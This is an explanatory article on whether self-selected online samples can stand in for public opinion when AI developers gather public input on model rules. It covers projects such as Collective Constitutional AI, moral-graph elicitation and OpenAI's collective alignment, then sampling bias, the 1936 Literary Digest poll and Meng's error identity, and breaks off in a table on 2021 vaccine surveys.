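# Can self-selected online samples stand in for public values when AI systems are given their rules?

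## Self-selected samples, random samples and the claim to speak for the public

Companies that develop AI models write rules for how the models should behave, such as what a chatbot should refuse to do or how it should talk about politics. Since 2023, several of these companies and some nonprofits have used public-input processes, which collect views from outside a company to shape a model's behaviour. A typical process draws on about a thousand people, most of whom signed up for online surveys on their own initiative, usually for a small reward. In one case, which the AI company Anthropic describes in *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans answered an invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" In a paper of the same title on the same project, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) described the resulting principles as the choice of "a representative sample of the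 American public".

For the purpose of writing rules, that description is true if the share of participants who back each rule is close to the share of all American adults who would back it. Nobody can poll every adult to check, so researchers have to judge the match from how the participants came to take part or from what is known about how they differ from other adults.

### How a person ends up in a sample

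In survey research, the population is the group that researchers want to describe. For a chatbot's rules, it might be all adults in the United States, everyone who uses the chatbot, or everyone it affects. The organisers have to choose one before anybody can say whether a sample resembles it. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw the sample. American pollsters often use the Postal Service's list of residential addresses, which covers most of the country. Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, pointed out that there is no complete list of email addresses, and that American law and the practices of internet providers would discourage mass emailing even if there were.

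Suppose the population is all US adults, and one of them is a bus driver in Ohio. She could end up answering a survey about AI in several ways.

In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a frame that covers nearly the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. If a computer picks the driver's address, she receives a letter that she can ignore, but she cannot volunteer to be picked. If the letter invites her to join a group that answers surveys repeatedly, mostly online, the group is called a probability-based panel. One example is the American Trends Panel, run by Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Some of these panels provide internet access to recruits who have none. Only the invitation is random, though. As Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* notes, researchers know the chance of selecting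 a given address or phone number, but not the chance that the person they reach will join.

More often the driver comes across the survey herself. She ticks a box while registering with a shopping site, or clicks a banner advertisement, then fills in a profile and confirms by email. She has now joined an opt-in panel, and the company that runs it sends her surveys that offer a reward. Very few people who see such an advertisement join. In one recruitment drive that Baker and colleagues describe, a banner appeared more than 17 million times and brought in 3,431 panel members, or about 0.02% of displays. In a 2003 study they cite, 59% of panel members mentioned the rewards as a reason for taking part, and 28% mentioned wanting others to hear their views.

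A survey marketplace is a platform that pools many such panels. The researcher specifies what kind of people to find and how many, and the platform recruits them through its suppliers. PureSpectrum, the company that recruited Anthropic's participants, advertises hundreds of suppliers on its *Sample Marketplace* page. The driver answers a few screening questions on a rewards site and is sent to whichever open survey still needs someone like her.

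In a social media poll, an account posts a question and anyone who sees it can respond, usually without anybody recording who answered. Social media polls and opt-in samples are both self-selected samples.

Quotas and weighting are the two standard ways to make a sample of volunteers look more like the population. A quota is a target for how many respondents of each kind to accept. One vendor in a Pew Research Center study (2018) set quotas for sex by age, sex by education, age by education, region, and race and Hispanic ethnicity. Once a vendor with quotas like these has enough women in an age group, it turns away any others who volunteer. Weighting changes how much each response counts after the sample has been collected. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts twice and everyone else counts a little less than once.

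Both methods assume that, within each group, the people who took part have the same spread of answers as those who did not. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) state this assumption for weighting in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*. Counting the driver twice makes up for a missing driver only if the missing one would have answered as she did. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman discussed an Italian sample whose designers had matched it to the whole country on seven characteristics. The averages for those seven agreed well, but Neyman found that agreement was often poor on characteristics not used for matching.

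When the organisers of a public-input process call their sample representative, they generally mean that it matches the population on a few characteristics. Anthropic's were age, gender, income and geography. They could not include opinions about chatbots, because the project set out to learn those.

### Random error and selection bias

If a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults a question, and then asks another 1,000, the two results will differ somewhat by chance. This is random error, and the margin of error measures its size. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a particular answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the pollster repeated the survey many times, the result plus or minus this margin would include the true figure about 95% of the time. With opinion evenly split, the margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 people, 6.9 for 200, 3.1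 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 2,000. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people, which is one reason so many surveys stop at about 1,000.

A process with 1,000 participants can have far fewer than 1,000 answers on any one statement. In the Anthropic project, people voted on only some of the statements. The 38,252 votes average at most about 139 for each of the 275 statements that passed moderation, and even a random sample of 139 people has a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points.

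Selection bias arises instead when the people who take part differ from those who do not in the opinion the survey measures. Imagine that half of all adults want chatbots to decline medical questions, but only 40% of the sort of people who join survey panels do. A survey of 1,000 panel members will probably come out within 3 points of 40%. A survey of 100,000 will probably come out within a third of a point of 40%, which is still about 10 points too low. The size of the bias depends on how strongly taking part is correlated with the opinion, and adding more respondents of the same kind does not reduce it.

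The standard historical example is the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that distributed 10 million straw-poll ballots before the 1936 presidential election. It got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. Baker and colleagues note that the magazine's polls had picked the right winner in every presidential election since 1920. A biased method can give good answers for years if the bias is small or doesn't affect the question being asked.

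The margin of error covers only the first kind of error because its formula requires known chances of selection, which volunteer samples don't have. Nobody knows how likely the bus driver was to see the advertisement and click on it, and people who never visit such sites had no chance of being included. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, therefore states in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval" for such surveys. It has the same plus-or-minus form, but it is only valid if the statistical model used to link the volunteers to the population is correct.

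Random selection does not eliminate selection bias either, because many of the people invited don't respond. Mercer (2024), a methodologist at Pew, reports in *Online Panel Sample Quality* that a large address-based survey by Pew had a response rate of 32% in 2024. He writes that probability-based panels include too many politically and civically engaged people and too few conservatives, Black and Hispanic adults, and people wary of the web. A poll's margin of error doesn't account for these problems or for a badly worded question. Random selection does limit the sources of selection bias to who is missing from the sampling frame and who declines, whereas an opt-in sample can also be biased by who chose to come forward.

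### From answers to rules

Recruiting participants is only the first step of a public-input process. The organisers then ask them questions, combine the answers, and turn the result into rules or training data. The developer then decides what to adopt.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one full pass through these steps. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, but was not asked to propose rules. To combine the answers, OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or a second automated procedure drafted changes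 to the document. Staff then reviewed the drafts against safety policy, product plans and practical limits, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

Other projects carry out the steps differently. Participants may write statements and vote on one another's, and the organisers may keep the statements that do well in every opinion group. The wording can also change. In the Anthropic project, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful" because the training method needed instructions in that form. The last step varies too. Before a 2023 process with 1,000 Americans, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI promised to consider the findings and respond to them, but not to follow them.

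Sampling error enters at recruitment and affects every later step, but those steps also introduce errors of their own. OpenAI acknowledges that it never went back to ask its participants whether the proposed changes were what they had meant, a problem that even a perfect random sample would not have fixed.

### Three claims a project can make for its participants

Organisers make different kinds of claims about the people they recruit, sometimes several in the same document, and the sample has to meet different requirements to support each kind.

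The most demanding claim is that the participants' answers measure what the public thinks. The Collective Intelligence Project reported from its 2023 process that "People want regulation", and it described the participants as demographically representative. A claim like this requires roughly the right percentages, so a large enough selection bias on the question itself makes it wrong. For example, a ten-point error could make 52% support look like 42%, which is no longer a majority. Baker and colleagues advised researchers in a 2010 report to avoid opt-in panels when they need accurate population figures, but acknowledged that plenty of research has other aims.

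A project can claim instead that it found broad agreement. Huang and colleagues argue that the high consensus among their participants points to common ground for tuning AI systems. Exact percentages matter less for this claim, because the same ten-point error turns 90% support into 80%, which most people would still call broad agreement. But the claim requires the sample to include the people likely to object. Their project admitted only people who had read about generative AI or talked about it with friends or family, so the consensus is not direct evidence about people who had done neither. The agreement also has to be sincere, because respondents who say yes to every statement will produce a consensus whatever they believe.

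The most modest claim is that the participants supplied ideas the developer lacked. For example, the public process produced a principle favouring responses that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, and Anthropic's own list had no close match for it. A single participant can contribute such an idea, and its worth does not depend on how many others share it. A sample used for this purpose needs variety. It can be badly out of proportion without much harm, but it loses the ideas of any group that is missing altogether. However, participants in the Anthropic project submitted 1,127 statements, far more than the developer could use, and the organisers relied partly on votes to decide which ones reached the model. Once votes are used this way, an idea's survival depends on how many participants like it, so the make-up of the sample matters again.

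## How AI public-input projects found their participants

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran one of the earliest of these projects in 2023. It produced what Huang and colleagues believe was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public. The organisers hired PureSpectrum to help recruit a sample of 1,002 American adults, matched to the national population on age, gender, income and geography. They relied on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics, which did not allow them to match on race.

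The organisers turned away people unfamiliar with generative AI. They added this screen after a pilot without it ran into data problems that teaching people about the topic had not solved. Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. For communities with little exposure to AI, they recommend making more effort to teach people what the systems can and cannot do.

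Participants used a web app built around Polis, an open-source platform where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each one. The instructions said that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that the AI researchers running it wanted the chatbot to behave in line with the public's values. Participants could add a statement only after voting on 30, or on all the available statements if there were fewer than 30. This requirement was meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense. The average participant cast 34 votes.

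The first participants needed something to vote on, so the organisers wrote 21 seed statements. In pilots without seeds, participants had often been confused and proposed things outside the exercise's scope. Seven of the seeds came from principles that Anthropic already used. The organisers chose the others to cover a range of opinions, including one on prioritising marginalised communities and one on protecting free speech even for offensive content.

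Staff then moderated the submitted statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that training could not deliver. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. Where they could, they reworded statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They ranked the 275 remaining statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together a statement's agreement rates in each opinion group of voters. They then worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution.

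After merging similar statements, the organisers had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. Both lists appear in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which reports an overlap of roughly 50% in concepts and values. Some of the public principles are specific, such as seeking clarification when a question is unclear. Others are hard to interpret, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one with the least jealousy towards humans. Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept the rest of the training the same.

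The organisers described their sample in several ways. In the 2023 document, Anthropic wrote that it had "sought a roughly representative sample" of US adults on the four characteristics. In the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues dropped "roughly" and wrote of "a representative sample" of US adults on the same characteristics. They concluded that their model seems to reflect some of the values of "everyday Americans". In the paper's ethics statement, however, they said they wanted to avoid "overly strong claims" that the participants' input represents the will of the US public as a whole. They also called the sample small and not globally representative. They did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly so that nobody would take the results to speak for particular groups.

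### Democratic fine-tuning and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, objected to the kind of material that Polis collects. They wrote that the Anthropic project had set out to find shared values but had found agreement on arbitrary comments, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Two people can vote for the same comment and mean different things by it. The three worked on an alternative at the Meaning Alignment Institute, with support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Lowe did most of the work while employed at OpenAI. The project is called democratic fine-tuning, and the paper calls its procedure for collecting values Moral Graph Elicitation.

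The procedure depends on an unusually narrow definition of a value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate enough for a real conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy counts as a value because it concerns something the person cherishes about the friendship. Under the paper's final definition, a value is a set of such non-instrumental criteria that people often use together in the same kind of choice. "Honesty" is too broad to qualify, so they split it into at least three values: matching one's claims to the evidence, speaking so that the listener won't misunderstand, and staying true to oneself when it is hard.

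Few people talk about their values in this way, so a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model interviewed each participant. It began with a question that a user might put to ChatGPT, and asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Participants could choose among three:

- a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do;
- a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework;
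- a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

Many people start with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asked questions to find out what they attend to when making such choices. It could ask what good the rule protects, or ask for a story from the person's own life or, if they couldn't think of one, about somebody they admire. It then checked that the criteria mattered to the person for their own sake and wrote them up as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could edit the card until satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the process produced a card for 97% of participants.

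In one interview, which is printed in full, the participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision of their own, the participant recalled a time in college when they thought they were pregnant and would have chosen an abortion. They changed their mind as their faith matured. In answer to further questions, they said they now tried to think of how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot offered a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their own religious beliefs.

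Many participants arrive at nearly the same value, so software compares each new card with the existing pool. If it finds one with the same meaning, the participant sees that card and says how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. Afterwards, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

In the next stage, participants vote on whether one value is wiser than another. For pairs of related values, GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who used to choose by one and now chooses by the other. Each participant reads three such stories, picked for their closeness to the participant's own value, and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. The paper defines value A as wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was important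 about B all along, or because A balances B against something else that matters.

If a majority of those asked agree that A is wiser, the software draws an arrow from B to A and labels it with the context, for example "When advising someone in distress". The values and arrows together make up the moral graph. In the paper's notation, the procedure takes a set of scenarios S and a set of users U and returns contexts, values and edges (the arrows):

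MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

A developer who wants to train a model also has to know which value ranks highest in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank for this, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. A simple count gives A and D one vote each. Under PageRank's usual settings, the scores of B, A and D are in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, because D inherits part of the support that A received from B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a post by asking everyone to refer the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card contributed to a branch of the graph where the highest-ranked value was "Faith-anchored personal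 growth", which directs ChatGPT towards the user's own conscience and relationship with their faith.

The project recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform where people sign up to take part in paid research. The sample matched the country on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The result was a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers left out the arrows in one small cycle, where the judgments about which values were wiser formed a loop. The paper ends with the graph and a description of how one might train a model on it.

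Klingefjord and colleagues describe their participants as "a representative sample of 500 Americans", and most of their claims are about how those participants felt about the process. They report that 89.1% felt well represented by it. When they showed people their own value in the finished graph, between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. They also claim that expertise rises to the top without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. Using a language model to search the transcripts, they found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgments came in, but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

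For comparison, they ran two studies on Polis, each with 300 people whom they describe as equally representative of the US. One repeated the Anthropic project, using its original invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the abortion question and used 25 opening answers from the main study as seed statements. The moral graph process scored higher than both on all the legitimacy questions that the authors considered relevant, such as whether people trusted the process.

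The authors acknowledge several limits. They recruited only Americans because of cost, and do not know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. GPT-4 writes the stories that people vote on, and a persuasive story might sway them. They also did not ask participants whether the process had consulted an appropriate group, which they count as a component of legitimacy.

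### OpenAI's collective alignment and CoVal

OpenAI's August 2025 project asked people to react to particular answers, whereas the two earlier projects had asked for rules or values. About a third of its roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. They originally came from more than 50 countries. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could write their explanations in their native language. OpenAI did not name a recruiting firm or report any quotas. It said that the pool included a wide range of perspectives "for a first test" across age, gender, race, education and AI use.

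OpenAI's researchers picked out the principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as "Be empathetic", "Avoid overstepping" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", and generated user questions to test them. One was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. For each question, a language model produced different views of the ideal answer and then wrote responses to match. Participants ranked four responses per question and did not have to read the Model Spec.

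Participants also did a second task with each question, which OpenAI described more fully in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) when it released the data five months later. They saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the model should meet the criterion, a negative one meant that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. No other participant saw these additions, so each has only its author's rating.

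Hitzig and colleagues then used language models to clean the data. They removed entries that didn't follow the instructions (one person had written "+1"), entries that contradicted themselves, and some that were unclear or had little to do with the question. That left 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria, which they published in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion calls for leaving out moral or religious commentary and another calls for including the Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per question. For the Senegal question, these call for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality, and simple analogies. The researchers say the core version often reflects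 the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

From the full version they can compute how well any response matches what the participants wanted. Each criterion that the response meets adds its average rating, r, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, n:

score = Σ (r × n^¼) ÷ the highest achievable total

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows much more slowly than the number of raters. At the same average rating, a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one that a single participant wrote in.

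To check whether these scores predict what people prefer, OpenAI ran a follow-up study with 982 people on 140 of the questions. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study, and the other 297 were new participants from 31 countries. Participants ranked three responses per question: the one ranked highest in the original study, a rewrite of it guided by the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to make it clearer and more helpful. When the criteria favoured one response over another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time in both groups. The criteria matched the combined ranking of all participants more often, on about 75% of pairs.

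In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "over 1,000 people worldwide" and "public input", and more often calls the participants "the crowd". Among the limitations, it noted that the group was small relative to the world's population and that the English requirement "and other criteria introduced selection bias". Hitzig and colleagues went further, writing that the data could not "support strong claims about how people in general would respond", and that "recruitment channels, eligibility rules, and opt-in selection shape the pool of participants". They hope others will build larger and more representative datasets of the same kind.

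### Anthropic's large studies of users and the public

In December 2025 Anthropic surveyed its own customers on a far larger scale. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's text as reprinted on the blog beSpacific, describes the method. Over one week, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The company had earlier tested the tool in 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 1,000 from the general workforce and 125 scientists.

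The study behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* had no quotas in the ordinary sense, because the invitation went to every account holder and those who wanted to talk did so. The interviewer asked people what they hoped for from AI, what they feared, and how this compared with their experience so far. Claude also helped with the analysis by picking out representative quotations. Anthropic says a small team there worked with the answers after identifying details were removed.

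The title of Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* refers to "people", but the text explains that they are Claude users. Anthropic describes them as people who already use AI and have begun to develop a sense of what it might do for them. The company believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes the participants as "81,000 Claude users in 159 countries".

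Anthropic commissioned a conventional survey at about the same time to reach people who don't use AI. It published the first results of this survey series, the Anthropic Public Record, in June (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from 1 November to 11 December 2025, drawing them from its online panel, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov treated the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as 52 separate samples, and set quotas within each for age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity.

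The target was about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in the least populous ones and Puerto Rico. YouGov ended up with 1,902 in New York and 232 in Alaska. Near-equal targets allow state-by-state results but give small states far more than their share of the total sample. Anthropic therefore weighted the answers by state as well as by the four characteristics used for the quotas. The appendix defines the population surveyed as the US "late-teen and adult internet population", but the weights match the sample to all residents aged 16 and over.

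Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. They also rated AI's ability at 14 kinds of work and answered questions about regulation. The most common hope was curing disease (48%), and the most common fear was job loss (64%). Most respondents (71%) wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The published results do not cover how a chatbot should answer particular requests, which was the subject of the earlier projects.

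Anthropic calls the survey "nationally representative" and gives a margin of sampling error of ±0.6 percentage points for the national figures. It writes that the Public Record is "the first time we've spoken to the general public". In its document on the 2023 project, Anthropic had described putting a question to about 1,000 "members of the American public".

### Links to the rules now in force

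OpenAI has made the most explicit promise to use a sample's views in a working rulebook. In August 2025 it said that the changes it had adopted from participants' input would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. When choosing proposals, staff considered risks that could not be assessed from the data, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to pass, whatever participants preferred. The Model Spec has continued to change, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reported a new version in the week to 1 November 2026.

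In its 2023 experiment, Anthropic applied public principles to a model it built for comparison. The baseline was Anthropic's own list, because the company was already using it to train the Claude models. Anthropic has since moved away from such short lists. In January 2026 it announced an 84-page constitution for Claude. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) reported that the document is meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" rather than hard-code a set of rules. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who helped write it, discussed the drafting of such documents in a talk at Yale Law School that March (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). When Anthropic published the Public Record five months after the constitution, it related the findings to its proposals for government policy, including mandatory safety testing by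 independent bodies, and did not mention the constitution.

The table sets out the recruitment and stated claims of each project. "Not named" means that the organisers published no name for the recruiter.

| Project and source | Recruiter | Matching and exclusions | Participants | Task | Result | Organisers' description of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023: Huang and colleagues | PureSpectrum | Age, gender, income, geography; not race; no one unfamiliar with generative AI | 1,002 US adults | Vote on statements and write new ones | 75 principles and a model trained on them | "representative sample"; in 2023, "roughly representative sample" |
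| Democratic fine-tuning, 2024: Klingefjord and colleagues | Prolific | Age, sex, political affiliation | 500 Americans | Chatbot interview, then judge which values are wiser | Moral graph of 85 values and 100 arrows | "representative sample of 500 Americans" |
| Two Polis comparison studies, 2024: Klingefjord and colleagues | Not named | Equivalent to the main study | 300 in each | Vote on statements and write new ones | Ratings of the process, for comparison | "equivalent representative samples" |
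| Collective alignment, 2025: OpenAI | Not named | Had to read English; no quotas given | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Rank four responses per question and rate criteria | Changes to the Model Spec; the CoVal dataset | "over 1,000 people worldwide" |
| CoVal follow-up, 2026: Hitzig and colleagues | Not named | 685 returning participants and 297 new ones | 982 | Rank an earlier response and two rewrites of it per question | A test of the criteria on 140 questions | Not enough for "strong claims about how people in general would respond" |
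| Interviews with Claude users, December 2025: Anthropic | Anthropic | Had to have a Claude.ai account | 80,508 in 159 countries | Interview with a version of Claude | Report on hopes and fears | "81,000 Claude users in 159 countries" |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025–26: Anthropic | YouGov | Age, gender, education, race and ethnicity within each state; aged 16 and over | 51,993 in the US | Online questionnaire | National and state percentages | "nationally representative" |

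## The view that only random selection supports claims about the public

Several of these projects called their samples representative although the participants had signed themselves up. Many survey researchers object to this use of the word. In 2010 Baker and colleagues reviewed the evidence on volunteer panels for an AAPOR task force and found "no generally accepted theoretical basis" for projecting results from such panels to the general population. They told researchers who use these panels to avoid claiming that their samples are representative. One member of the task force, Doug Rivers of Stanford University, disagreed with the conclusions and asked the others to take his name off the report.

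Prominent defenders of this view today include Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher at Stanford, and researchers at Pew Research Center. They accept that volunteer samples can sometimes be accurate. Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of methods at Pew, says in Pew's *Q&A* (2026) that opt-in polls may give much the same result as random ones on what adults as a whole think about a topic, such as whether they approve of the president. Baker and colleagues made a similar concession about election polls. Defenders of the view object that nobody can tell beforehand which volunteer results to trust.

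### What random selection protects against

When a computer picks addresses at random from the Postal Service's list, the Ohio bus driver's chance of getting a letter does not depend on her opinions about chatbots or anything else. If everyone who got a letter replied, the sample would differ from the population only by chance, and the margin-of-error formula would give the likely size of the difference. This would be true of every question, including those nobody had thought of when the letters went out. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the soup is well stirred, however big the pot.

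Volunteer samples lack this protection because the decision to take part can depend on the opinion the survey measures. People with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to answer an invitation to pick rules for a chatbot, and people who distrust AI may never visit a rewards site. Quotas for age and income will not reveal either problem.

The defenders also cite past comparisons of survey accuracy. For *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, MacInnis and Krosnick (2019) had eight survey firms ask separate samples of American adults the same questions in 2012. They checked the answers against large federal surveys on topics such as asthma, blood donation and grocery spending. Random samples were the most accurate, whether the firms reached people by telephone or online. Mixtures of random recruits and volunteers did worse, and samples from opt-in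 panels did worst. Weighting by demographics did not change that order. Kennedy listed eleven studies that had found opt-in surveys less accurate and two that had found them just as accurate in a 2022 lecture, *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*.

These comparisons mostly concern facts about people's lives, because that is what government statistics record. There is no official figure for how many Americans want a chatbot to refuse medical questions. A panel could misestimate asthma rates but accurately measure opinions about chatbots, or the reverse.

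### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

Textbooks have long blamed the *Literary Digest*'s wrong prediction, probably mistakenly, on its mailing list, which came mainly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the well-off during the Depression. The magazine's final count, which History Matters reproduces, gave the Republican Alf Landon 1,293,669 straw votes and President Franklin Roosevelt 972,897. Roosevelt then won about 61% of the vote.

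Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this with a Gallup survey from May 1937, which included questions on whether people had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it, and how they had voted. Counting only votes for the two main candidates, Lusinchi estimated that 56.6% of the people on the mailing list supported Roosevelt, against 62.5% of actual voters. If everyone had replied, the magazine would have predicted the right winner. But only 42.9% of those who replied chose Roosevelt. Of the total error of 19.6 points, 5.9 came from the mailing list and 13.7 from who chose to reply. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi thinks that opponents of the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme, used the poll to protest.

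The evidence is rough, because Gallup's survey was itself a quota sample, and 64% of the people in it who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi had to reweight the answers to allow for this. Still, it's hard to find a clearer case of people taking part in a poll because of the opinion it was meant to measure.

The case is also awkward for defenders of random selection, because most of the error came from people who received an invitation and ignored it, as people also do with random surveys. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, showed that the magazine could have picked the right winner by weighting its replies by how people said they had voted in 1932, although its percentages would still have been far off.

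### Meng's identity

Meng worked out exactly how such an error arises. For any sample, random or not, the gap between the sample's average answer and the population's is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the population who would say yes. The largest value σ can take is 0.5, when opinion is evenly split. The term ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part, and negative if they are less likely.

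The formula follows from algebra, with no assumption about how people came to be in the sample, though Meng does assume that they answer truthfully. If everyone in the population is given a 1 for taking part and a 0 for not, the sample average is the population average of (taking part × answer), divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance between taking part and the answer, again divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of taking part is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the formula's middle term.

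Suppose 1,000 volunteers stand in for 260 million American adults on an evenly split question. The middle term is about 510 and σ is 0.5, so the error is about 255 times ρ. A correlation of 0.000228 is enough to produce an error of 5.8 percentage points, the average Pew found for opt-in samples in 2023. The typical error (the standard error) of a random sample of n people is 0.5/√n, which reaches 5.8 points when n is 74. The 1,000 volunteers would therefore be about as accurate on this question as a random sample of 74 people.

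The correlation is that small partly because only four people in a million take part, so taking part can't correlate strongly with anything. Even if all 1,000 volunteers said yes, which would be an error of 50 points, ρ would be only about 0.002. The example is easier to judge by counting volunteers. An error of 5.8 points means that 558 said yes and 442 said no, so people on the yes side were 26% more likely to take part. That is a real difference in behaviour, but a plausible one for a survey about AI.

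Meng's own example uses a far larger sample. From a big 2016 election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting one's choice, meaning Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report theirs. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the actual error would be about 2.5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make people surer of a wrong answer.

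Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Meng could estimate it for 2016 only because the election supplied the true result. The organisers of a public-input process have no such result, so they cannot show that their ρ is small, nor can a critic use the identity to show that it is large.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can rarely measure ρ, but they could during the pandemic because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting vaccinations while several surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of those surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

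| Survey | Whom it invited | Share of invitees who took part | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Random sample of active Facebook users | 1% | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random sample of households with a known phone number or email address | 6–8% | About 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Members of a panel recruited by post from random addresses | 50% | About 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

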